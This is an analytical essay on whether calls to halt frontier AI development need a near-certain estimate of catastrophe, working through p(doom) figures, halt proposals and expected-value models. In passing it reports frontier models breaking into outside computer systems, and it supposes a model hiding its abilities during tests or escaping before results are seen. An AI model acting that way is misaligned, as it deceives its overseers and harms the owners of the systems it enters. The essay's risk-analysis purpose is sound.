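# Does a call to halt AI development require near-certainty of catastrophe?

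## Catastrophe estimates, halt proposals and how they might be linked

A handful of companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at any given time. Superintelligence would be AI that outperforms the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. Some researchers, including some who train frontier models, think superintelligence could kill everyone or permanently take control away from humanity. They worry mainly because nobody has solved alignment, the problem of making an AI system's behaviour and goals match what people want.

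Some of these researchers want governments to stop frontier development, but they differ widely on how likely catastrophe is. A few think it is almost certain if development continues. Others put the chance at 50% or well below and still want a stop, while some researchers with the same or higher estimates would rather continue and invest in safety research. Whether a halt makes sense only to someone nearly certain of catastrophe depends partly on what the estimates mean and partly on what kind of halt is proposed.

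### What a p(doom) measures

A person's p(doom) is their stated probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. Published estimates cover almost the whole range from 0 to 100 percent. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* lists Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, at 99.99 percent and reports that Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, considers doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose work underlies modern AI, says 10 to 20 percent, and told CNN that anyone who offers such a number is reporting a gut feeling. Nobody can check these guesses against past frequencies, because there have been no AI catastrophes. The estimates differ partly because people disagree and partly because they are answering different questions.

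People who estimate the chance of catastrophe may have different events in mind. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, count as existential any outcome from which humanity never recovers its full potential, including extinction, permanent disempowerment and a totalitarian regime that nobody can remove. They reserve "catastrophic" for harm to roughly a tenth of the world's population from which recovery is still possible. Two people with identical beliefs about the future will give different figures if one counts only deaths and the other counts every existential outcome. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, put a 25 percent chance on things going "really, really badly", according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, a phrase that could cover many outcomes short of extinction.

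Estimates also differ in the time span they cover and the conditions they assume. Suppose someone thinks that superintelligence has a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2040, and a 40 percent chance of killing everyone almost at once if it arrives. Her probability of extinction from superintelligence by 2040 is about 20 percent, but her probability of extinction given superintelligence is 40 percent. A newspaper could print either figure as her p(doom).

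Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment work at OpenAI, answered several of these questions separately in 2023. He used "powerful AI" to mean AI that makes human labour obsolete.

| Outcome | Christiano's estimate (2023) |
|---|---|
| AI systems take over | 22% |
| of which: systems that humans built | 15% |
| of which: later systems that AI built | 7% |
| Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI | 20% |
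| of which: because of an AI takeover | 11% |
| of which: for other reasons, such as more destructive wars | 9% |
| Humanity irreversibly damages its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% |

The 46 percent is the sum of 22 percent for takeover, 9 percent for mass death without a takeover, and 15 percent for other lasting mistakes, such as a permanent dystopia or unwise commitments made during very fast change. He could therefore truthfully have given his p(doom) as 11, 20, 22 or 46 percent on the same day. He counted takeover and death separately because he thought many people might survive under AI rule. His ten years also run from the invention of powerful AI, not from the date of writing. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, has given a figure for "the next decade", which is not obviously comparable with any row of the table.

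Christiano's figures also took into account that people would try to prevent the outcome. When readers pressed him on this, he said the chance of a takeover by human-built systems would be more like 50 percent, instead of 15, if nobody tried to avoid it. If the neglect went on indefinitely, he thought the chance was more likely 80 or 90 percent, though he doubted that "no effort at all" described a coherent scenario. One reader put the chance of disaster above 95 percent if whatever governments and companies try proves insufficient. That condition explains much of the gap between the reader's figure and 15 percent, though Christiano did think there was also a real disagreement. If the same reader gave society a 40 percent chance of a response that removed the danger entirely, the overall figure would be 0.6 × 0.95, or 57 percent.

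Deciding whether to halt requires comparing the probability of catastrophe if development continues with the probability if governments attempt a halt, counting evasion, failure and later resumption. An all-things-considered p(doom) combines the two, weighted by how likely the speaker thinks a halt is. Someone who expects governments to step in will report a lower number partly because of that expectation, so it would be a mistake to cite that number as a reason not to step in. Similarly, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects the picture of AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, because the risk depends on what developers and governments do.

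Christiano's more recent statement is conditional in this way. In September 2026, the week he joined OpenAI's board, he wrote that if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expects humanity to lose control of it permanently, and that most people could then die. This need not mean he has changed his mind since his 2023 estimate of 22 percent, which also covered cases where alignment improves in time.

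Even with the event, the period and the conditions pinned down, the numbers are soft. Christiano asked readers to treat his as having half a significant figure, and said he might answer 50 percent one day, 66 the next and 33 the day after. Broad bands suit figures of this quality better than exact comparisons do:

- a low estimate is below 10 percent;
- a moderate estimate is from 10 to 50 percent;
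- a high estimate is above 50 and up to 90 percent;
- a near-certain estimate is above 90 percent.

Hinton's range, Amodei's 25 percent and all three of Christiano's main figures are moderate. Yampolskiy's estimate falls in the near-certain category. Christiano's estimates vary enough from day to day to move between moderate and high, so which side of a boundary a person falls on should not matter much.

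### What counts as a halt

A halt is an enforced stop to developing more capable frontier AI. This excludes a voluntary pause, which a company can end whenever it likes. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* that OpenAI and Anthropic both took steps to pause training in the summer of 2026 while they investigated incidents in which their models had broken into outside computer systems. But on August 28, OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than anything it had released.

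A slowdown is also different from a halt, under which the capabilities of the best models would stop rising. Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks can keep up, and added that progress would still seem fast.

A proposed halt to AI development may last for a fixed period, last until certain conditions are met, or be indefinite. The best-known proposal for a fixed pause is the open letter published in March 2023 by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit group. Its signatories asked for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. In October 2025, the signatories of another public statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and controllably and the public strongly supports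 it. This target was narrower than the 2023 letter's, because models could keep improving up to the threshold of superintelligence. An indefinite ban has neither an end date nor a condition for lifting it, but a conditional ban could also become permanent in practice if scientists never reached the required agreement.

Some proposals combine these forms. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) says the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wants AI research and development paused as soon as possible while governments try to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks fail and China's leaders seem determined to race regardless, the group would want development to resume, but only as fast as needed to avoid losing to China.

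A risk estimate that easily justifies a six-month pause might not justify an indefinite ban, because the pause would delay the benefits of AI very little, while the ban might forgo them altogether. But six months may be too short to make anything safer, in which case even that small delay would not be worthwhile.

Another proposal, easy to confuse with a halt, is to build the ability to stop later. In June 2026 Anthropic called for a globally coordinated pause mechanism, the first frontier company to do so explicitly, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to work with other countries on the technology and institutions that would let people "deliberately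 pace" automated AI development, arguing that society may need more time and currently has no way to get it. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, and Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, told Fortune (2026) that "they don't want a pause".

The commentator thezvi (2026) has long drawn the same distinction between pausing and preparing to be able to pause. His *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* also relays a count from the evening of July 28, when about 4 percent of the staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had signed, including a much larger share of their well-known employees. The 1,171 signatures are evidence of support for being able to pause but should not be read as votes for a halt, although some signatories wanted more than the letter asked for. Leo Gao of OpenAI commented beneath the letter that survival requires coordinating to slow the race.

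### The argument of September 2026

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had trained models for three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and posted a seven-part thread on X. He wrote that both companies were racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives", and that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, publicly replied that Coxon was right. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, reported that the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

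Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had worked at Anthropic for only four months and had left before any of his equity vested, so he had nothing to gain from talking up the company's value. He still held equity in OpenAI. The agreement of colleagues who stayed probably counts for more than his testimony. Their figures are still personal judgements, and The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* pointed out that Hubinger's was neither a measurement nor a company forecast.

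The estimates that alarmed the public were mostly moderate. Lambert (2026), who regards even these as among the most extreme views of the risk, observed in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire* that "moderate probabilities of mass extinction" reached the masses. To explain the shock, Axios's reporters asked readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety announcing, before takeoff, a one-in-ten chance that the next generation of aircraft ends in catastrophe. They added that inside a laboratory, a 10 percent p(doom) can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a technology without precedent. Most newcomers thus encountered a case for stopping AI that did not involve near-certainty of catastrophe.

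People's recommendations varied much more than their descriptions of the danger. Coxon tentatively proposed a halt, writing in his sixth post that preventing a race might require "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities" (quoted in paddo, 2026, *I Agree With Jacob*). A commentary in Fortune (2026) noted that his most direct appeal was to fellow researchers, whom he urged to call for different conditions. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a ban on superintelligence. Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, while maintaining that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Security specialists who spoke to Hall for *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* looked at the same break-ins and argued for tighter oversight and better security practice. One of them, Artem Dinaburg of Trail of Bits, declined to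 predict the future.

According to paddo, Amodei's reply proved that the dispute was about who keeps control of the technology and had never been about the danger. That may be right, but people who agree on the danger can also disagree about whether a halt would work or how much would be lost by waiting. Amodei's reply alone is not enough to tell which of these disagreements divided him from Coxon.

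### Three questions

The evidence on whether justifying a halt requires near-certainty of catastrophe consists of arguments. Decision models compare the expected value of halting with that of continuing, while ethical and regulatory principles limit the risk that some people may impose on others. If a coherent model with defensible values supports a halt at, for example, a 20 percent chance of catastrophe, then near-certainty is not logically necessary. It is much harder to establish whether the model's assumptions about the effect of a halt and the downsides of delay are true in the real world.

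Near-certainty of catastrophe is not enough to justify a halt, because the halt might not reduce the risk. Someone who thinks catastrophe is 95 percent likely may also expect a halt to fail, either because secret projects would continue or because development would resume with nothing learned. A halt that left the risk at 95 percent would achieve nothing, but one that lowered it to 85 percent might be worth a great deal. Judging whether a halt would lower the risk requires evidence about enforcement, rival states and what researchers could do with the time. Lifland, for instance, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the United States' lead over China, and so probably requires an international agreement. Even a very high p(doom) would not show that such an agreement is achievable.

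The evidence on whether people's estimates of catastrophe predict what they recommend is observational, and consists of surveys and the recorded positions of named researchers. One researcher who says 20 percent and calls for a ban is enough to show that the combination exists. A survey is needed to show how common it is, because the people who publish their estimates are not a random sample. Ideally, the same respondents would give both a probability and a policy. A correlation would not prove that the estimate drives the recommendation, because both could follow from something else, such as how far a person trusts AI companies or governments. The pattern of opinion also cannot show what any given estimate justifies, since a researcher who calls for a halt at 20 percent may be reasoning badly, as may one who opposes it at 60 percent.

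## The probability at which halting has the higher expected value

Expected value is the standard way to compare choices whose results are uncertain. To calculate it, you multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the products. A lottery ticket with a 10 percent chance of paying $100 has an expected value of $10, so it is a good buy at $5 for anyone who cares only about average winnings. The same method gives a break-even probability of catastrophe, at which halting AI development and continuing it have equal expected value.

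### The break-even condition

Let p be the probability of catastrophe if development continues, and q the probability if governments attempt a halt, whether or not it holds. Give catastrophe a value of 0, and a good outcome that arrives without delay a value of 1. Continuing is then worth 1 − p. A halt ends well with probability 1 − q, but the good outcome comes later and is worth only 1 − d, where d is the share of its value lost to the delay. Halting is better when

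(1 − q)(1 − d) > 1 − p,

which rearranges to

d < (p − q) / (1 − q).

The right-hand side is the largest cost of delay at which a halt is still worthwhile.

| Risk if development continues (p) | Risk if a halt is attempted (q) | Largest tolerable cost of delay (d) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | about 5% |
| 30% | 10% | about 22% |
| 95% | 94% | about 17% |
| 95% | 95% | none |

Cutting the risk by one percentage point in the third row justifies a larger sacrifice than cutting it by five points in the first, because it increases the chance of a good outcome by a larger proportion. Someone who thinks catastrophe is very likely also expects to lose little by waiting. The chance of a good outcome rises from 5 to 6 percent in the third row, an increase of a fifth, and from 90 to 95 percent in the first, an increase of only about an eighteenth.

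Near-certainty of catastrophe is neither necessary (first row) nor sufficient (last row) for halting to have the higher expected value. The result depends on how much the halt lowers the risk and how much value is lost by delaying.

One can also fix those two quantities and solve for p. If a halt removes a share r of the risk, then q = (1 − r)p, and the break-even probability is d / (r + d(1 − r)).

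| Share of the risk that the halt removes | Break-even p if delay costs 1% | If delay costs 10% | If delay costs 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2% | 18% | 67% |
| 10% | 9% | 53% | 91% |
| 1% | 50% | 92% | 99% |

If a halt would halve the risk, it would need a probability of catastrophe above 90 percent to have the higher expected value only if the delay reduced the value of a good future by more than about 82 percent. Demanding near-certainty before halting is therefore coherent, but it amounts to believing that a halt would barely reduce the risk or that waiting would destroy most of the value of a good future. Most of the disagreement should be about those two beliefs.

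The formula is crude in several ways. It leaves out the value of the years spent waiting, when billions of people would go on living lives that an early catastrophe would have cut short. Counting those years favours a halt. The formula also gives a permanent ban no value, because the good outcome never arrives, although most people would consider a future without superintelligence worth having. And it assigns every catastrophe a value of zero, although some could be much worse than extinction and others arguably better.

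### How much does delay cost?

The threshold depends mostly on how much of the value at stake lies in the far future. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom concluded that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth delaying space settlement by over 10 million years. Our local supercluster of galaxies has roughly 10 trillion stars, and if each could support 10 billion people, every second of delay forgoes more than 10 trillion potential lives. But galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay we could realistically cause would last years or decades.

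That figure fits the formula if the good future lasts a billion years, since 10 million years is 1 percent of that. A 50-year halt would lose 0.000005 percent of that future's value. If the halt also halved the risk, it would have the higher expected value at any p above about one in ten million, which is far below any estimate in the public debate. This is one reason some advocates of a ban say that the exact p(doom) hardly matters.

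The conclusion depends on the ethical premise that welfare adds up across people regardless of when they live, though Bostrom allows that this premise can be weakened somewhat. The conclusion does not hold for someone with a person-affecting view, which counts only people who exist or will exist whatever we choose. That person has to weigh the risk of catastrophe against the risk that people alive today will die of old age before the benefits arrive, a trade-off Bostrom returned to in a 2026 paper. In the 2003 paper, Bostrom also wrote about technology in general and did not propose halting anything.

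Liron Shapira, a supporter of the campaign group PauseAI, applied similar reasoning to AI in *Pausing AI is positive expected value*. He supposes that superintelligence has a 50 percent chance of going well if it arrives by 2034, and 70 percent if humanity waits until 2100 and uses the time for safety research. He values a good outcome at $10^26 and puts the cost of 66 years of extra death and suffering at $10^24, or 1 percent of that. Rushing is then worth about $5 × 10^25 and waiting about $7 × 10^25. In the terms used above, p is 50 percent, q is 30 percent and d is 1 percent. Waiting has the higher expected value for any d up to almost 29 percent, so it would still be the better choice if the cost of delay were 25 times Shapira's estimate.

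The calculation is much less robust at lower estimates. Shapira thinks that anyone whose p is 5 percent or more should reach the same conclusion, and suggests adding 20 points or more to their initial chance of success. But someone whose p is 5 percent starts with a 95 percent chance of success, so they cannot add 20 points. If delay loses 1 percent of the value of success, the halt would have to cut their risk from 5 percent to about 4, which is possible but needs a separate argument.

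Shapira's numbers also imply that a permanent ban would beat continuing only if catastrophe were more than 99.999999 percent likely. His baseline is a future in which AI never exceeds human intelligence. He puts catastrophe at $10^18 below that baseline, and a good superintelligent future at 100 million times that amount above it. This enormous upside makes the losses from a temporary halt look small, but a permanent ban would forfeit it. Someone who valued the ordinary human future more highly, say at half the value of a good superintelligent one, would prefer a perfectly effective permanent ban at any p above 50 percent.

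### A pause at 5 percent

Lukas Gloor wrote in a 2024 post, *AI pause can be the best course of action*, that a five-year pause would clearly be good if there were a robust argument that it would cut the risk from 5 percent to 4, despite the preventable deaths in the meantime. His own estimate of the risk was 70 percent, but he was frustrated that critics thought only a very high estimate could justify a pause.

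By the formula, cutting the risk from 5 to 4 percent justifies a loss from delay of just over 1 percent. On Bostrom's 2003 view, a five-year pause loses almost nothing, so the benefit far exceeds the loss and Gloor is right. But about 0.75 percent of the world's population dies each year, so nearly 4 percent would die during the pause. If only people now alive counted, and most of what they stood to gain came after superintelligence, the pause would not be worth it. Calling the example "clearly" good therefore depends on giving weight to future generations.

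Readers raised two objections. One thought that 5 percent was still more than many sceptics would grant. Gloor answered that his claim was conditional, and that he had not meant to suggest every sceptic would accept the figure. The other argued that if campaigners tried and failed to stop GPT-5 and then each of the next two models, and nothing terrible happened, people could come to ridicule the idea of a pause just before it was needed. This reader would not have supported the pause movement at the time even with a 5 percent risk of doom, preferring to wait until danger was close.

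The loss of credibility has not happened so far. OpenAI has released GPT-5 and several successors, and support for at least being able to pause has grown, including inside the AI companies. The objection is still good in principle, because a failed attempt at a halt can make a later attempt harder, and q should include that effect.

Gloor had already accepted that a pause might be hard to lift after an alignment breakthrough, or might let a hostile country catch up. But he thought critics should consider the best pause advocates could realistically obtain, rather than one designed with no attempt to limit side effects.

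### When to stop waiting

A halt also exposes humanity to other dangers for longer. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Joe Carlsmith puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from other causes, such as engineered pandemics or nuclear war, at about 0.1 percent a year. Carlsmith works at Anthropic but wrote this in a personal capacity. If safe superintelligence would remove both those risks and ordinary death, he reckons, another year of delay is worthwhile to someone who cares about the survival of civilisation if it lowers the risk from misaligned AI by at least 0.1 percentage points. For someone who cares about the lives of existing people, it would have to lower that risk by at least 1 percentage point. He thinks such reductions would be easy to achieve for some years, though perhaps not for decades.

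This affects whether Shapira's 66-year wait is worthwhile for people with low estimates. At 0.1 percent a year, the chance of some other existential catastrophe before 2100 is about 6 percent. The wait is still clearly worthwhile for someone with a p of 50 percent, but for someone with a p of 5 percent it would be a mistake even if it eliminated the risk from AI altogether. When one of Shapira's readers pointed out that civilisation might collapse without superintelligence, he replied that he doubted this would affect the conclusion. He was right for the probabilities he chose, but not for the lower estimates held by some of the people he was trying to persuade.

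A simple model from 2021 shows where the waiting should end. Suppose the only goal is to reach a good long-term future. Each year humanity has a probability b of going extinct from other causes, and a superintelligence built today would destroy humanity with probability x. Safety research lowers x by a fraction k each year. A year's wait removes about kx of AI risk, and costs about b(1 − x), because the other dangers matter only in the cases where AI would have gone well. The two are equal when

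x = b / (k + b).

With b at 0.1 percent and k at 10 percent, humanity should wait until the risk from AI falls to about 1 percent before going ahead. If b is 0.3 percent, the threshold is about 3 percent, so accepting a risk of a few percent can be rational. A government that fears its own destruction more than human extinction might use a b of 1 percent and accept a 9 percent risk of killing everyone.

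These thresholds are for the risk that remains after waiting, not the risk at which a halt first makes sense. With the first set of numbers, someone who puts the current risk at 20 percent would want a delay of about 30 years. If research lowered the risk by only 1 percent of its current level each year, the threshold would rise to 9 percent, because further waiting would reduce the risk so little. Slow progress on safety is thus a reason to accept more risk, which is uncomfortable but follows from the assumption that superintelligence is the only way to escape the other dangers.

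Carlsmith says some advocates of restraint talk as if a halt were worthwhile even at a risk of 1 percent or less, without asking how fast the risk would fall. Some want something like a formal proof of safety before development resumes. If the other dangers are real, he argues, holding out for that standard could do more harm than it prevents.

### What if catastrophe is not worth zero?

*The standard case for delaying AI* disputes assigning zero value to a future in which AI replaces humanity. An asteroid that wiped out complex life would also wipe out all future value, but AI systems that replaced humanity could go on to build their own civilisation. If those systems had experiences or preferences that mattered morally, an impartial utilitarian could not treat the takeover as the loss of all value. The essay accepts that human extinction would be terrible for the people alive at the time,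 but argues that the astronomical future value Bostrom estimates may not depend on human survival.

To include this objection in the formula, let v be the value of the world after a catastrophe, as a share of the value of a good outcome. The tolerable loss from delay becomes (p − q)(1 − v) / (1 − q(1 − v)). If v is one half and a halt cuts the risk from 30 to 10 percent, the tolerable loss is about 11 percent instead of 22. If v is 1, halting has no benefit. If the catastrophe involves suffering on a vast scale, v is negative and the case for halting is stronger than under the original formula.

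It is hard to say how much this matters. In the comments, one reader complained that the essay assumes without evidence that AI and human civilisations have comparable value. The reply was that an AI civilisation might be better or worse than ours. But ignorance about v does not justify setting it at 1. Someone who thinks a future run by misaligned AI is equally likely to be worth nothing or as much as a human one should set v at one half, which roughly halves the tolerable cost of a halt in the example but still leaves it large. On Bostrom's assumptions about the cost of delay, v would have to be extremely close to 1 to change the answer.

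### When a halt raises the risk

The more serious objection to a halt is that q might not be smaller than p, as it has been so far. Carlsmith gives a simple example of two countries racing. If your country builds superintelligence first, the chance of extinction is 50 percent. If the rival does, it is 60 percent. If neither rushes, it is 10 percent. A halt by your country alone then raises the risk from 50 to 60 percent, so it can't be justified on these grounds even if nothing is lost by delay. A halt by both lowers the risk to 10 percent and would be worth it even if delay lost 44 percent of the future's value. Although p is 50 percent in both cases, whether your country should halt depends on whether the other does too.

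*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) reports a similar gap in a more detailed model of a leader and a follower. In that model, the probability of catastrophe is 6.7 percent after a two-year pause that both sides respect, and 29 percent after a pause by the leader alone, timed as well as possible and devoted to safety work. If AI takes twice as long to progress from automating software engineering to outperforming top experts, the figures are 26 and 49 percent. In both versions, the probability is over 20 percentage points higher when the leader pauses alone. These figures follow from assumed inputs and are not measurements.

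Even without a rival, a pause can come at the wrong time. The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, separates two sources of danger. One is the danger of having a model of a given strength in the world, which builds up with every month it is in use. The other is the danger of each step to a stronger model. A pause stops the steps, but the existing model remains dangerous. In the simplest case, where development afterwards resumes along the same path, a short pause lowers the total risk only if

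m × A > w.

Here A is the remaining danger, m is the fraction of it that a month of safety research removes, and w is the monthly danger of a halt.

Gan's numbers come from the AI Futures Project, which in its worked example gives an 18-month sprint to AI that outperforms experts a 75 percent chance of ending in a permanent loss of human control. If the leading company pauses for a year at the start and moves its research computing power into safety, the risk falls to 15 percent. A pause that begins after month 16.7 raises the risk, because the current AI system is already very dangerous by then and little of the sprint is left for the pause to make safer. If safety research achieves nothing, limiting the computing power available for capability research, which is one form of slowdown in the project's model, raises the risk by 5.4 percentage points.

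If every danger in the model were ten times smaller, A and w would both shrink tenfold, and the inequality would hold in exactly the same cases. So two people whose estimates of the danger differ tenfold, but who agree about how productive safety research is, should agree about whether and when a pause lowers the danger. They could still disagree about whether the reduction is worth the delay.

Few halts would go exactly as planned. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published Plan A, a proposal for a verified international slowdown that would spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of a year (Axios, *First look*, 2026). In *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, a co-author puts the chance of a great future at 95 percent with a well-run ten-year version of the plan, 50 percent with a crude slowdown enforced only by caps on computing power, and 20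 percent with no slowdown. The co-author still thinks slowdowns that come too early or are badly run can do net harm, because they can use up political will and the lead over rivals, and leave the world with more computing power for a faster race afterwards.

Another member of the team estimates a 50 percent chance that an international deal would collapse or seriously degrade within ten years. Suppose p is 30 percent and a halt leaves a risk of 10 percent if it holds and 40 percent if it collapses into a faster race. With a 50 percent chance of collapse, q is 25 percent, and the tolerable loss from delay falls from 22 percent to under 7 percent. If the chance of collapse is above two in three, the halt increases the risk.

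PauseAI's *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?* concedes that a purely national pause, or an international one without proper enforcement, could be worse than none. It proposes a treaty backed by sanctions and, in extreme cases, military force, with governments tracking sales of specialised chips to find secret projects. It would also allow approved training runs so that safety researchers could keep learning from larger models.

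Secret projects become more of a problem the longer a halt lasts. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of a halted leader's computing power would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. He expects research to slow during a halt, which would give more time, but he doubts that governments could enforce one for decades. A halt of a few years may therefore have a much lower q per year of delay than a thirty-year halt, even though the thirty-year halt is sometimes the best option under the simple deployment model.

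### Stopping on a warning sign

Besides halting now or continuing regardless, governments could let development continue and commit to stopping it if a specified danger sign appears. Under such a conditional pause, for example, a developer might have to stop once its model can do most of the tasks needed to copy itself to other computers and keep running there. It could resume only after showing that the danger is under control.

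The advantage is avoiding the losses from a halt if AI turns out to be safe. Suppose there is a 25 percent chance that alignment is hard. If it is, continuing leads to catastrophe 80 percent of the time, and halting does 20 percent of the time. If alignment is easy, there is no catastrophe either way. The overall probability of catastrophe is therefore 20 percent if development continues (p) and 5 percent if it halts (q). The table gives the expected value of each policy as a percentage of the value of a good outcome without delay.

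| Policy | If delay costs 20% | If delay costs 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Continue regardless | 80 | 80 |
| Halt now | 76 | 90 |
| Halt on a sign that always comes in time | 91 | 94 |
| Halt on a sign that comes in time half the time | 86 | 87 |

Waiting for a warning sign before halting is better than both alternatives when delay loses a lot of value, even if the sign is unreliable. When delay loses little, halting at once is better unless the sign is reliable. In this example, with a 5 percent loss from delay, the sign would have to come in time in about 73 percent of the dangerous cases for waiting to be better. False alarms would raise that percentage.

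Waiting also gives safety researchers stronger models to study, and people who would never support an immediate halt may agree to one triggered by evidence. Carlsmith thinks the case for gaining the ability to stop, which he calls "building the brakes", is especially strong. Someone with a moderate p could reasonably oppose a halt today and still want one as soon as a model fails a test, because her estimate might then be much higher.

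The main weakness is timing. In Gan's scenario, three quarters of the danger comes in the last three of the 18 months. Starting the pause immediately is best in the basic version. Waiting until month 9 helps appreciably only if safety research becomes three times as productive over that time and half of what researchers learn early on goes out of date, and even then the pause leaves a risk of 27 percent instead of 30. Gan's model omits the chief benefit of waiting because it does not include warning signs, but it shows that the window for acting on them could be so narrow that a test first failed in month 17 would come too late.

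A model could also hide its abilities during a test, or escape before anyone sees the results. A treaty takes years to negotiate, which is part of why PauseAI wants a halt now. Governments that waited for a warning sign would need inspectors, legal powers and an agreement with rival states in place before it appeared.

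## Models that count benefits to people alive and aversion to risk

Bostrom's 2003 argument counts everyone who might live over the next billion years, so almost any delay is worthwhile. Someone who counts only people alive today has to give much more weight to the harm of delay, because about 170,000 people die every day and a superintelligence that did what we wanted might save most of them. Economists also ask how much an enormous increase in wealth is worth to people who already live fairly comfortably. Depending on the answers, the break-even probability of catastrophe can be well below 1 percent or above 90 percent.

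### Now or never

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, works out what people alive today should want if they cared only about the length and quality of their own lives. His first model has two options, launching superintelligence immediately or never. Without it, he assumes, the average person has 40 years left. If the launch goes well, medicine improves until everyone has the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent a year, and people live another 1,400 years on average. If it goes badly, which happens with probability p, everyone dies at once. Launching gives a life expectancy of (1 − p) × 1,400 years, so it is better than never launching when

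p < 1 − 40/1,400,

or about 97 percent.

Most of that figure comes from the assumption that superintelligence would cure ageing. If it added only 20 years to the average life, the threshold would be 33 percent, or 67 percent if life also became twice as good.

The 97 percent threshold is also for a permanent ban, and a halt of a few years gives up much less. Bostrom compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a heart condition that will otherwise kill the patient. But a patient who turns down the surgery today can still have it next year, when the surgeon may be better.

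### Waiting for safer AI

Suppose developers could launch superintelligence at any time, and safety research lowers the risk by a fixed percentage each year. People go on dying in the meantime. Let m be the yearly death rate before launch (2.5 percent, which gives an average of 40 years), n the death rate after a successful launch (0.07 percent), and r the yearly rate at which research lowers the risk. Life expectancy is highest if humanity waits until the risk has fallen to

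(m − n) / (m + r)

and then goes ahead. If the risk is already lower than that, there is no reason to wait.

| Yearly fall in risk from research | Risk at which to launch | Best wait if risk starts at 20% | If it starts at 50% | If it starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | none | none | 14 years |
| 5% | 32% | none | 9 years | 18 years |
| 20% | 10% | 3 years | 7 years | 9 years |
| 50% | 3% | 3 years | 4 years | 5 years |

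At many moderate estimates, therefore, even someone who cares only about people alive today should want to wait several years. The risk needed to justify waiting approaches the first model's 97 percent only if research achieves almost nothing. Very fast research progress also shortens the wait, because the work is soon done.

The formula is nearly the same as in the 2021 deployment model, but it uses the yearly chance that a person dies instead of the yearly chance that humanity goes extinct. If research lowers the risk by 10 percent a year, this change raises the threshold from about 1 percent, for someone trying to secure humanity's long-term future, to 19 percent, for someone trying to maximise the life expectancy of people alive now.

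These thresholds are probably too high for short waits. A constant death rate of 2.5 percent gives the right average lifespan but too many deaths in the first few years, because most people are not old. The actual death rate is about 0.75 percent a year. At that rate, with research lowering the risk by 5 percent a year, the first year of waiting is worthwhile at any risk above about 12 percent, rather than 32 percent. More people would die in each later year of waiting, as the people now alive grew older.

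Replacing the 1,400 years with a million would raise the 32 percent in the table only to 33, because a longer life also gives people more to lose from a failed launch. One reader, who called the 1,400 years arbitrary, wrongly claimed that a million would have made immediate launch the best choice in all but extreme cases.

### Discounting, quality of life and the value of extra years

Bostrom then adds other considerations one at a time. The table shows one case, in which the risk starts at 50 percent and research lowers it by 5 percent a year.

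| Assumptions | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Every year of life counts equally | 9 years | 32% |
| Each year counts 3% less than the year before | 15 years | 23% |
| The same, and life after launch is twice as good | 6 years | 37% |
| The same, and extra years have diminishing value | 9 years | 31% |

Discounting favours waiting here because it reduces the value of the distant centuries that a successful launch would add, but barely reduces the weight given to the danger of dying soon. Discounting has a much larger effect on the choice between launching now and never launching, where a 3 percent rate lowers the threshold from 97 percent to 44 percent.

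The prospect of a better life after launch is a reason to hurry, but only up to a point. In this case, even an infinitely good future would not justify an immediate launch at a risk above 52 percent. A better future also makes it more important to reach that future, and waiting for a safer launch improves the chances of doing so.

Diminishing value means that a tenth extra decade of life is worth less than the first. Few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them immediately. The curve Bostrom takes from health economics makes a doubled lifespan about 1.67 times as valuable, so the coin flip is worth only 84 percent as much as the life a person already has, and they should refuse it. The same curve lowers the original 97 percent only to 93, because the possible gain there is much larger.

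### Why go fast and then pause?

The models described so far assume that a year of safety research achieves the same amount whenever it happens. Bostrom expects it to achieve much more once the finished system exists, because researchers could test that system under tight controls and use it to speed up their own work. He supposes some weeks or months of very rapid progress, then about a year of fast progress, and then a gradual return to slow progress as the easier problems run out.

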